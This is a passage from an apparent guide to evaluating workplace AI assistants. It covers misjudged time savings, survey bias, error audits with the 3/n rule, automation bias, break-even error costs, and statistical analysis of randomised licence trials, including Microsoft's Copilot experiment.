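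The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Screen recordings suggest where some of the time went. When the programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing requests, waiting, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one programmer lost at least an hour on an attempt with AI before starting again by hand.

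The experiment was narrow. The programmers had worked on their software for an average of five years, and the projects were large and old, with strict quality standards. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models several generations behind those of late 2026, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The belief in a 20% speed-up also comes from only 16 people. The slowdown is probably out of date, but the mismatch between belief and measurement may not be. In the spring of 2026, METR knew of no other study that had recorded both the believed and the measured effect in the same people.

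Office workers seem to make a similar mistake about small jobs. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments with 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short article. One sample of American adults predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another sample was randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without GPT-4o while a hidden timer ran. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were ten seconds slower.

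People accurately predicted how long they would take working alone, but they expected to take 43 seconds with the chatbot and took 86. On average, they spent 49 seconds writing the request and 38 on the reply, and they seem to have left much of this out of their estimates. The gap would probably be smaller for an assistant that summarises an email thread at one click, and for a job that takes all morning. These were also predictions, whereas trial surveys ask people to look back.

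However, experience with AI did not correct the illusion. In a further experiment with 592 people, working alone was quicker on average, but people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to agree that it was. They also chose AI for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started by working alone. If the same happens over months in an office, users' estimates of time saved will rise as they use the assistant more, even if the actual saving stays the same.

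One likely cause is that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a related study of 1,237 people, found no overall difference in completion time between people with and without AI, but those with AI rated the work 0.61 points easier on a seven-point workload scale. The correlation between effort and time was only 0.26. The researchers did not test whether the lower effort caused the misjudgement, but it would explain why work feels faster with the assistant. Easier work is a real benefit, and a separate question about effort lets people report it without counting it as time saved.

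People's idea of the normal pace also shifts. One of the IT professionals interviewed by Abou Khamis and colleagues said that going back to manual research felt emotionally bad, since a day's work by hand took 15 to 30 minutes with AI. Another could no longer imagine working without it. After a year with an assistant, such people have little recent experience of working without one to compare with. Some may also have become slower at unaided work through lack of practice, so even a correct estimate of how long the job would take them today without the assistant could exceed the time it would have taken if they had never had one. Several interviewees also said that people overlook repeated requests and checking when they judge how productive AI makes them.

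### Who answers, and what they hope for

Enthusiasts are more likely to answer questionnaires, and evaluators can use usage logs to correct part of the resulting bias. Suppose logs show that 40% of licence holders use the assistant every week, but these weekly users make up 210 of the 300 respondents. They report saving an average of 30 minutes a day, while the 90 lighter users report 5. The plain average is 22.5 minutes. Weighting each group by its share of licence holders gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 minutes.

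Weighting responses by usage does not correct for satisfied people being more likely to reply than dissatisfied people who use the assistant equally often. To check for this bias, the organisers can telephone 50 randomly chosen people who did not reply and ask them two questions, one on satisfaction and one on time saved. If most of the 50 answer and their answers resemble the survey responses, the bias is probably small. The calls take one person a day or two, and they would have been well worth making in the cross-government trial, where nearly two-thirds of licence holders did not reply.

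People also answer with the consequences in mind. The cross-government trial was part of a government initiative to spread the use of AI, and 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot. Users who hope to keep their licence have a reason to report saving more time, and those who know that their department's leaders are keen may do so out of politeness. Employees who fear redundancy may instead be unwilling to report that software now does two hours of their work a day. In the North Carolina pilot, the share of people worried about jobs and skills rose from about one in six to more than four in ten.

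Organisers can't predict which motive will be stronger. They can weaken both by keeping individual answers from managers and by telling users, if it is true, that their answers won't affect licences or jobs. Anthropic's survey of its own staff began by asking for the respondent's name, which is a practice to avoid.

### The case for surveys

Despite these errors, METR still argues for asking people how much time AI saves them, even though its own experiment did much to discredit their estimates. Surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside a company, while randomised trials are expensive and become more so as people grow reluctant to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, and tried to ask a better question.

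Most surveys ask about speed, meaning how much longer the respondent's work would have taken without AI. METR also asked about value, meaning how much more their work is now worth to them, their team or their leaders. The two differ because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who finishes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

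With AI, the work she used to do in a day would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work she now does in a day would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, assuming she knows how much time AI saves on each task and divides her time sensibly. If documents and code changes are only partly interchangeable, so that value is the square root of the product of the two counts, the gain is 41%.

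The more AI speeds up some tasks, the wider this range becomes. If code changes used to take five hours and now take one, the gain is 67% on the work people did before AI and 200% on the work they do now, while value rises by 124%. Asking people how long last month's work would have taken without AI gives the highest figure, 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick. The extra analyses in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, which nobody would have done without Copilot, may have been Cadillac tasks.

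As expected, respondents reported a larger median gain in speed (3 times) than in value (1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question). METR asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. METR designed the questions about months and fractions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. Two surveys can therefore get considerably different results because of wording alone.

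METR also looked for answers that contradicted each other, such as a gain on one question and a loss on another, or working time that added up to 150% or more. It gave points for each anomaly and removed the ten people with more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no anomalies. METR then read the seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of these people and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It found two other claims suspicious, thought one person's agents were doing a lot of work, and could not judge the remaining two.

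Such checks catch careless answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking their answers were more realistic, though they may have over-corrected. The survey is also weak evidence about people outside the sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

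METR advises companies to define exactly what they want to estimate and to ask about value rather than speed. It also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge colleagues' gains with less bias than the colleagues do. It recommends a shorter questionnaire than its own, which tired people, and repeating the survey with the same respondents to compare their forecasts one year with their reports the next. An ordinary employer can follow most of this advice, but managers in a trial have their own reasons to give favorable answers and may know little about how an individual's day has changed.

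An employer can also measure how accurately its own staff estimate the time they save. After a test with set tasks, it asks the people who had the assistant how much time they saved and compares their answers with the measured difference between the groups. If they think they saved 12 minutes per task and the difference was 8, their estimates are 50% too high. Correcting estimates from everyday work by the same proportion may not be exact, but it is better than assuming they are right.

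### A set of questions

The questions below draw on the scales and surveys described above. Before the trial, ten people should answer them aloud to someone who notes where they hesitate, because some readers may subtract the time spent checking the assistant's work from phrases like "time saved" and others may not. To keep the questionnaire under ten minutes, the organisers can give the usability scale to a random half of the licensed group and the workload scale to the other half. Users' reports of errors need separate treatment because users can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

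| Question | Who answers, and when | What the answer may be used for | What it should not be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, will the assistant be useful in my job? (Afterwards: has it been?) Rated 1 to 5, as in the survey by Shoghli and colleagues | Everyone before the draw for licences; the licensed group again at the end | Seeing whether the assistant met expectations, and in which expertise groups it did not | Showing that work improved |
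| How satisfied are you with the assistant? Five options, as in the survey by Chen and colleagues | Licensed group, midway and at the end | Deciding whether people like it, and whom to interview about why | Estimating time saved |
| How likely are you to recommend it to a colleague who does the same job? 0 to 10 | Licensed group, at the end | A Net Promoter Score to compare with other software in the same organisation | Comparison with another employer's average mark |
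| The ten statements of the System Usability Scale | Half the licensed group, at the end | Choosing between two assistants, and finding out whether training or design is a problem | Judging the quality of the work |
| The NASA Task Load Index, about one named task | Half the licensed group and half the comparison group, straight after the task | Showing whether the work feels easier | Showing that it was quicker |
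| How many minutes did you spend on email yesterday? (And on two or three other common tasks) | Both groups, on several random days | Estimating time saved, from the difference between groups chosen by lot | Judging individuals |
| How many minutes did the assistant save you yesterday, after checking and correcting? | Licensed group, on the same days | Finding the tasks that deserve a timed test | Calculating what the licences are worth |
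| Without the assistant, how long would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's? Adapted from METR | Licensed group and, about their teams, managers | Following the same people from one year to the next, with the wording unchanged | Stating how much more the organisation produces |
| What have you stopped using the assistant for, and why? | Licensed group, at the end | Improving training and choosing harder set tasks | Counting how common a problem is |

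## Testing reliability

When an assistant rarely makes serious errors, most users never get one. Suppose it makes a serious error, such as citing a repealed rule, in one answer in 500. Someone who uses it five times a week in a 12-week trial gets 60 answers and has an 89% chance (0.998⁶⁰) of getting no serious errors. If 1,000 people use it this often, about 120 of their 60,000 answers will contain a serious error. Nearly nine in ten users could honestly report no serious errors, so somebody has to check the answers to find the 120 errors.

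### What a clean sample supports

In an audit, people who know the subject check a random sample of the assistant's answers. Suppose they check 300 and find no serious error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and less when *p* is higher. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For a sample of any size *n*, the limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

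highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/*n*.

A demonstration of 50 answers with no serious errors shows, at 95% confidence, only that the serious error rate is below about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such answers, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. An assistant that makes a serious error in one of every 500 answers, on average, would still pass a 300-answer audit with no serious errors about 55% of the time.

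If the auditors find one serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*. They should choose the sample size beforehand, because a team that keeps adding answers until the error rate looks acceptable will usually reach that point. If the IT department repairs the fault behind an error, the auditors need a new sample and cannot just remove the error from the old one.

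The rule assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the auditors check ten answers from each of 100 users and find no errors, but errors have a correlation of 0.1 within users. The inflation factor for trials that assign whole teams is then 1.9, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.57%. The auditors have to assume a value for the correlation because they can't estimate it from a sample with no errors. It is better to check one answer per user, from as many users as possible.

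In an October 2026 experiment, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, draft 140 short briefs with figures from company filings, and an automatic check found no errors. By the rule of three, that supports an error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs drew on only 20 sets of filings, about seven briefs each. If errors in briefs from the same filings had a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be 3.4%.

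Auditors also miss errors. If they would notice only 80% of serious ones, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. The result applies only to the version they tested and the files it could search at the time. If somebody saves an outdated policy to a shared folder in December, the assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about it, even if the auditors found no serious errors in November.

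### Why users' reports undercount

In its Copilot pilot, the Department for Business and Trade asked the 300 people whose diaries it analysed whether they had ever encountered false or misleading information presented as fact. Twenty-two per cent said yes, 43% said no, 11% did not know and 22% gave no answer. The rest had not used Copilot. The share who had noticed such information could be anywhere from 22% to 55%, depending on the people who did not know or did not answer. People who encountered it and believed it would have answered no.

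Users' answers also depend on what they use the assistant for. In the department's interviews, users who mostly had Copilot adjust the tone of their own email drafts did not encounter such errors. Some said they did not check everything, particularly work they were not going to share. In another survey, reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model. More than half of those people recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a method that fails when a false statement is well written.

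Feedback buttons provide even less evidence. In early data from Adobe's assistant for business customers, Maharaj and colleagues found that users gave no feedback on 76% of interactions and that one person gave about 30% of all the feedback.

Experts tend to notice more errors than novices, so they report more even when the assistant is equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors in experts' work and 100 in novices' work, and that experts notice half of them and novices a tenth. If everyone reports what they notice, the organisers receive 50 reports from experts and ten from novices. The assistant would look five times as reliable in the novices' work, although 90 errors remain there, compared with 50 in the experts' work. Dividing each group's reports by the share of errors it notices would recover the true figure of 100, but the organisers can learn that share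 only by testing people on work with errors the organisers already know about.

Errors of this kind sometimes go unnoticed and end up in published research papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for references to works that do not exist and found them especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. Inexperience may be one reason, but these teams may also use AI more.

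### Grading errors by severity

A count that gives a misspelt name the same weight as an invented legal deadline is not much use to an employer. Adobe's assistant helps marketers use the company's software and look things up in their own data. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, sort its errors by what the user can do about them:

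| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing answer that the assistant made up |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong and the user can't recover | A general error message, however the user asks |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong but the user can recover | A misunderstood question that works when the user rephrases it |

Adobe aims to keep severity 0 errors below 5%. For a department that asks 1,000 questions a week, that would still allow almost 50 convincing wrong answers a week before anyone checks them.

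It is hard to decide whether something "looks wrong", since an expert and a novice will disagree. Maharaj and colleagues replaced that judgement with a series of narrower questions and used a decision tree to turn the answers into a grade. When markers disagree, an expert decides. More simply, an employer can grade each error twice, as a typical novice and a typical expert would see it. The repealed rule would be severity 0 for the trainee and severity 2 for the caseworker who knows the new one.

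Adobe's scale also leaves out the harm an error does. A convincing wrong answer about where to find a menu wastes a few minutes, but one about a customer's right of appeal can lead to a lawsuit. The employer therefore needs a second scale that grades the consequences of errors, for example *no harm*, *someone has to redo the work* and *someone outside the organisation suffers*. The organisers should write down examples of each grade before they see any results.

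To use its markers' time well, Adobe now has a program pick a weighted set of questions and answers that together resemble the whole, instead of drawing answers purely at random. A set of 400 chosen this way estimates the mix of errors as precisely as 555 drawn at random. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to such a sample, so an organisation that wants to use the rule should stay with random draws. Adobe also invites its own specialists to try to break the assistant with obscure jargon and contradictory instructions. This is a good way to find faults but doesn't show how often users would run into them.

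### Auditing finished work in both groups

Users correct some of the assistant's mistakes and make others of their own, so the error rate of its answers can differ from that of the organisation's letters. An audit should therefore include separate random samples of the assistant's answers, the licensed group's finished work and the comparison group's finished work from the same weeks. Suppose auditors find serious errors in 10% of the assistant's drafts, 6% of the licensed group's letters and 3% of the comparison group's. Licence holders are catching many of the assistant's errors, but they still send out three more faulty letters per 100 than their colleagues do. Without the comparison group, a manager might attribute all six faulty letters per 100 to the assistant.

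Such an audit has five steps:

1. Draw the samples at random from everything staff completed, and not from work that they offer.
2. Spread each sample across as many people and weeks as possible, with a planned number from each expertise group.
3. Have experts mark the finished work without knowing which group it came from.
4. Give them a checklist of possible errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), no more than three experts in ten mentioned any particular type of hallucination unprompted, and one caught a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. A checklist brought out many more.
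5. Grade every error for severity and consequences, and correct any real letter that needs it.

The checklist should cover omissions, which are easy to miss because nothing on the page is wrong. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, *One note in three* (2026) found a verified failure in a third of the medical notes, and 23% of the 618 failures were omissions. AI reviewers can miss omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so AI reviewers may help auditors decide where to look, but auditors still have to confirm each error.

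Comparing the two groups takes a lot of marking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, the auditors need about 750 pieces of work from each group. At 15 minutes a piece, that is 375 hours, or 750 if two people mark each piece. To detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, they would need about 11,700 pieces from each group, and few employers could do that much marking. For the rarest errors, planting mistakes and measuring how many of them people catch is more practical.

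### Who catches planted errors

*Over-reliance* means trusting an assistant more than its abilities justify. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although both groups had taken a 20-hour course that covered checking AI output. Both groups had the assistant, so the trial shows how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would do better without any.

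Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

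In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, sometimes with GPT-4's verdict beside the example. On the kind of example that GPT-4 got wrong, the trained tutors were wrong 52% of the time without AI and about 70% with it, while the others were wrong 54% of the time without AI and about 80% with it. Bad advice therefore added about 18 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 26 to the others'. Averaged over all rounds, including the one without AI, the error rates were 66% and 74%. The trained tutors had an average age of 22 and did no better than the untrained people when working alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about real experts.

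The tutors also overrode GPT-4 more often when it was right, and scored lower overall. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports the same pattern in earlier studies, with experts tending to reject good advice and novices to accept bad advice. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found one likely reason. Experts more often broke up the task and reviewed the answers critically, while novices more often copied and pasted after a superficial check. A trial that measures only how many bad answers people accept will make the most suspicious users look best, so it should also count the good answers they reject.

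Citations can make over-reliance worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and again after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more inclined to see support for the assistant in the sources. Still, Copilot also links to its sources, and an employer should not assume that the links protect users from its mistakes.

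The choice of denominator can make over-reliance look rare or common. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one in 17 cases, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which this could have happened. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of 7% among medical experts assessing tissue samples, which is 38 of all 560 assessments made with AI, including those where the advice was good. Organisers should publish the share of planted errors that people accepted and, separately, how often the assistant makes such errors.

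An employer can plant errors in its set tasks but should not do so in live work, where a planted mistake might reach a customer. Each participant might get ten drafts, four of which contain one error each, such as a wrong total, a repealed rule, an invented reference or a missing condition. The employer can use the six clean drafts to identify participants who reject everything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so the drafts should contain both subtle and obvious errors.

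With 50 people in each expertise group, each group has 200 chances to catch an error. If the correlation within people is 0.1, these are equivalent to about 154 independent chances. A catch rate of 50% would then have a confidence interval of about 42% to 58%, which is narrow enough to tell experts from novices if they differ as much as in the example above. The measured rates will probably be higher than in normal work, because people look harder in a test and because errors in four drafts out of ten keep them more alert than errors in one out of 500.

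### What an escaped error may cost

If an assistant saves time but lets more errors through, the employer has to weigh one against the other. Suppose the licensed group saves 18 minutes per task and makes three more escaped errors per 100 tasks than the comparison group. If each one takes *c* minutes to put right later, then

net saving per task = 18 − 0.03 × *c* minutes,

which is zero when *c* is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. This *break-even cost of an error* is the ratio that Lijo applied to the Boston consultants. A wrong date that takes five minutes to correct is far below 600 minutes, and the assistant is worth having. A wrong decision on a benefit claim that leads to three days of work on an appeal is well above it.

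The ratio of time saved to extra escaped errors can change the decision about who gets a licence. If novices save 25 minutes per task and make five more escaped errors per 100 tasks, they break even when each extra error loses 500 minutes. If experts save 10 minutes per task and make one more escaped error per 100 tasks, they break even at 1,000 minutes. Novices save more time, but licensing them is riskier for the employer.

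Lijo's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The ratio hardly depends on his authority, since it is simple algebra and health economists have long used the same method to compare a treatment's cost with its benefit. But its accuracy depends on its inputs, and three assumptions deserve testing.

The break-even cost depends on how accurately the audit measured the extra errors. With 750 pieces of work from each group and error rates of 3% and 6%, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, so the break-even cost could be anything from about 350 to 2,000 minutes. With 200 from each group, the interval includes zero, so the break-even cost has no upper limit.

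The break-even calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60% in both groups, the three extra errors look like 1.8, and the break-even point appears to be 1,000 minutes instead of 600. An imperfect audit therefore makes the assistant look better than it is, even when auditors miss the same share of errors in both groups. Organisers can estimate how much auditors miss by planting errors in the work being audited.

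The calculation also uses the average time lost to an error. Suppose that 97 of every 100 escaped errors take ten minutes to fix and the other three take 20,000 minutes each because they lead to lawsuits. The average is 610 minutes, just over the break-even point, although 97 of the 100 errors fall far below it. An audit that found 30 escaped errors would have a 40% chance of including none of the serious ones, in which case the assistant would look well worth using. The employer should look at the consequence grades as well as the average, and may reasonably decide that some errors are unacceptable however much time the assistant saves.

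Lijo's theory of how much people check has weaker support. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. Suppose an error takes κ minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to repair, while one that escapes takes *c* minutes to deal with. A sensible worker then stops checking when the chance that an error remains has fallen to κ/(*c* − *R*). If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it 10 and dealing with an escaped one 600, that threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. As long as the assistant's error rate is above the threshold, a better assistant shortens the checking but leaves just as many escaped errors. For a novice who needs 20 minutes to find an error, the threshold is 3.4%.

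This would explain why better tools improve speed more than quality, but the theory assumes that workers treat the harm from a missed error as their own, when it usually falls on a colleague or a customer. It assumes that longer checking always helps, but a trainee may never spot a breach of a rule they have not heard of. It also allows only one error per draft. Even the best of the three medical scribes averaged 0.45 failures per note, while only a third of all notes were faulty, so some notes must have had more than one.

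The only direct test so far used AI reviewers, not people. Lijo had a model check briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a mistake. This fits the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse. The theory also predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but in a related test nearly every review checked either everything or nothing.

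The same arithmetic gives a standard for the most ambitious claim, that staff no longer need to check the assistant at all. In the example, checking is a waste of time only if the error rate is below 0.85%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is this low takes about 350 audited drafts of the same kind of work with no errors. The count restarts after a change of model.

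## Estimating the effect, overall and by expertise

By the end of a trial, the organisers have usage logs, marks for set tasks, questionnaires and audit results. With 20 outcomes, three expertise groups and two periods, they can calculate 120 differences between licensed and comparison staff. Even if the assistant had no effect, about six of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. The organisers therefore need to decide which differences matter before they see any results.

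### A plan written before the data

Two pages are enough. For a trial that aims to cut the time staff spend on email, the plan might read:

- *Main outcome.* Hours a week on email, from the logs, averaged over months three to six.
- *Who counts.* Everyone, in the group to which the lot assigned them.
- *Adjustment.* Each person's email time in the eight weeks before the draw.
- *Taking up the assistant.* Using it in at least half the weeks.
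- *Expertise.* Novices and experts, divided at a score of 8 on the test before the trial. The question is whether the assistant's effect differs between them.
- *Other outcomes.* Time in meetings, marks on the set tasks and serious errors, with a correction for several tests.
- *Decision.* Buy if the whole confidence interval lies above a saving of half an hour a week.

The organisers should date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the team. They can still change it for a good reason if they report the change. After a pilot of 66 trials, Lijo finalised the hypotheses and analysis code for his experiment on AI reviewers. During the main run, he found that a stray character in three company names was making some searches fail. He corrected it, reran the 23 affected trials and described the fault in the paper.

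The plan needs a correction for multiple tests because each test can produce a false alarm. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant has no effect. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so an assistant with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a significant result in one test, but a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one in 20 independent tests.

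*Holm's method* keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four outcomes have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.30. The first passes because 0.010 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The second fails because 0.020 is above 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so only one outcome counts as significant, instead of the three that would count without a correction.

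A more lenient approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of announced findings that are false alarms. The usual version compares the same four p-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and counts two outcomes as significant. Dillon and colleagues used such a method in Microsoft's experiment, which tested many outcomes. This approach suits exploratory work, but Holm's method is safer if a single false alarm could lead to a purchase. A good reason to have only one main outcome is that it needs no correction.

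### The effect of being offered the assistant

The *effect of being offered the assistant* is the average outcome of everyone assigned a licence minus the average outcome of everyone else in the trial. The first average includes people who never opened the assistant. An employer deciding how many licences to buy needs this figure because the employer will pay for unused licences too.

Baseline measurements can make the estimate more precise. Subtracting each person's baseline from their later result helps only if the two have a correlation above 0.5. Below that, the changes vary more between people than the later results do. A regression that predicts the later result from the baseline and from whether the person was assigned a licence is usually better. At a correlation of 0.6, subtraction leaves 80% of the original variance and regression leaves 64%.

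### The effect on those who took it up

Suppose that licensed staff save an average of 11 minutes a day compared with the comparison group, and that 60% of licensed staff and 5% of the comparison group use the assistant regularly. The analyst can use the random assignment of licenses to work out how much regular users saved. Comparing regular users with everyone else would bring back selection bias.

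Since a lot assigned the licences, both groups contain roughly the same mix of people. About 5% would use the assistant regularly whether or not the trial gave them a licence, and about 40% would not use it regularly even with one. The remaining 55% use it regularly only if the trial gives them a licence. If the licence changes nothing for the 5% and the 40%, their results are the same in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. The whole saving must therefore come from the 55%:

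effect of being offered = 0.55 × effect on those who took it up,

so

effect on those who took it up = 11/(0.60 − 0.05) = 20 minutes a day.

The 20 minutes is the average time saved by people who became regular users because they got a licence. It may not apply to the reluctant 40%, so an employer cannot assume that compulsory training would save them 20 minutes. Dividing also adds no evidence. If the confidence interval for the 11 minutes runs from 5 to 17, the interval for the 20 minutes runs from about 9 to 31, and if one interval includes zero, so does the other.

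The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. A lot decided who was offered a licence.
2. Nobody uses the assistant less because they received a licence.
3. There is no spillover between the two groups.
4. The licence affects people's work only by making them regular users.

The fourth is the hardest to defend, because it means occasional use has no effect. Suppose another 30% of licence holders use the assistant occasionally, nobody in the comparison group does, and occasional use saves five minutes a day. These people contribute 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 of the 11 minutes, so the regular users saved 9.5/0.55, or about 17 minutes, instead of 20.

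The result also depends on where the analyst draws the line. In this example, the same saving of 11 minutes gives three very different answers:

| What counts as taking up the assistant | Licensed group | Comparison group | Estimated saving, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 90% | 5% | 13 |
| Regular use | 60% | 5% | 20 |
| Use every working day | 25% | 3% | 50 |

An analyst can inflate the estimated effect by defining use strictly. Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, showed that turning a graded treatment into a yes-or-no one can inflate estimates substantially. Angrist, Santos and Tecchio (2025) point out in *One Instrument, Many Treatments* that random assignment doesn't prevent this.

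Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, propose checking this assumption by calculating the gap in take-up between the two groups at every possible cut-off. If the licence only moves people across the chosen cut-off, the gap should not shrink as the cut-off rises to that point or grow after it. Here the gap shrinks from 85 points for any use to 55 for regular use, the chosen cut-off, so some people must have become only occasional users. The 20-minute estimate is reliable only if occasional use saved them no time. Passing the check would not prove the assumption true.

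The analyst can avoid this problem in two ways. One, used by Angrist and colleagues, is to average over everyone whose use changed by any amount. In the example, the 85% who went from no use to occasional or regular use saved an average of about 13 minutes (11/0.85). The other is to divide by the difference in the amount of use. If licensed staff use the assistant on 2.4 days a week and comparison staff on 0.2, a saving of 55 minutes a week is 25 minutes for each extra day of use. This figure is a weighted average, and the tenth hour of practice may well save more or less than the first.

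### Microsoft's experiment in 66 firms

Dillon and colleagues calculated both effects for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's marketing team recruited large firms that were interested in adopting Copilot early. Each firm selected at least twice as many workers as it had licences to allocate, then chose at random which of them received one. The smallest group had 68 workers and some had more than 500. The firms handed out the licences between September 2023 and April 2024, and most kept to the random assignment for 24 weeks. The researchers excluded two other firms that agreed to take part but did not assign licences randomly.

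Microsoft's software recorded the work of all 7,137 participants from May 2023, at least four months before any of them had Copilot. Before the trial, the licensed group spent 11.6 hours a week on email and the comparison group 11.7, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of the 25 measures checked. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among licensed workers with the change among unlicensed colleagues in the same firm. A reorganisation or a quiet summer in one firm would affect both groups, so its effect would cancel out.

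| Outcome per week, unless stated | Average before | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
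| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours (not significant) | +0.2 hours (not significant) |
| Time to finish a document | 187 hours | −5 hours (not significant) | −10 hours (not significant) |
| Time to finish a document with several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

The document times run from the first edit until 90% of the editing is done, so they include nights and weekends. The gain in email-free time is largely the email saving measured another way, because spending fewer minutes in Outlook leaves longer gaps between visits.

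The confidence interval for the email saving runs from 0.9 to 1.7 hours a week, and people with Copilot answered about as many conversations as before. For meetings, the interval runs from a saving of half a minute a week to an increase of ten minutes, which practically rules out a useful saving. The result for documents is much less conclusive, with an interval running from 19 hours faster to 9 hours slower. The meetings and documents results are both "not significant", but only the one for meetings is good evidence that little changed.

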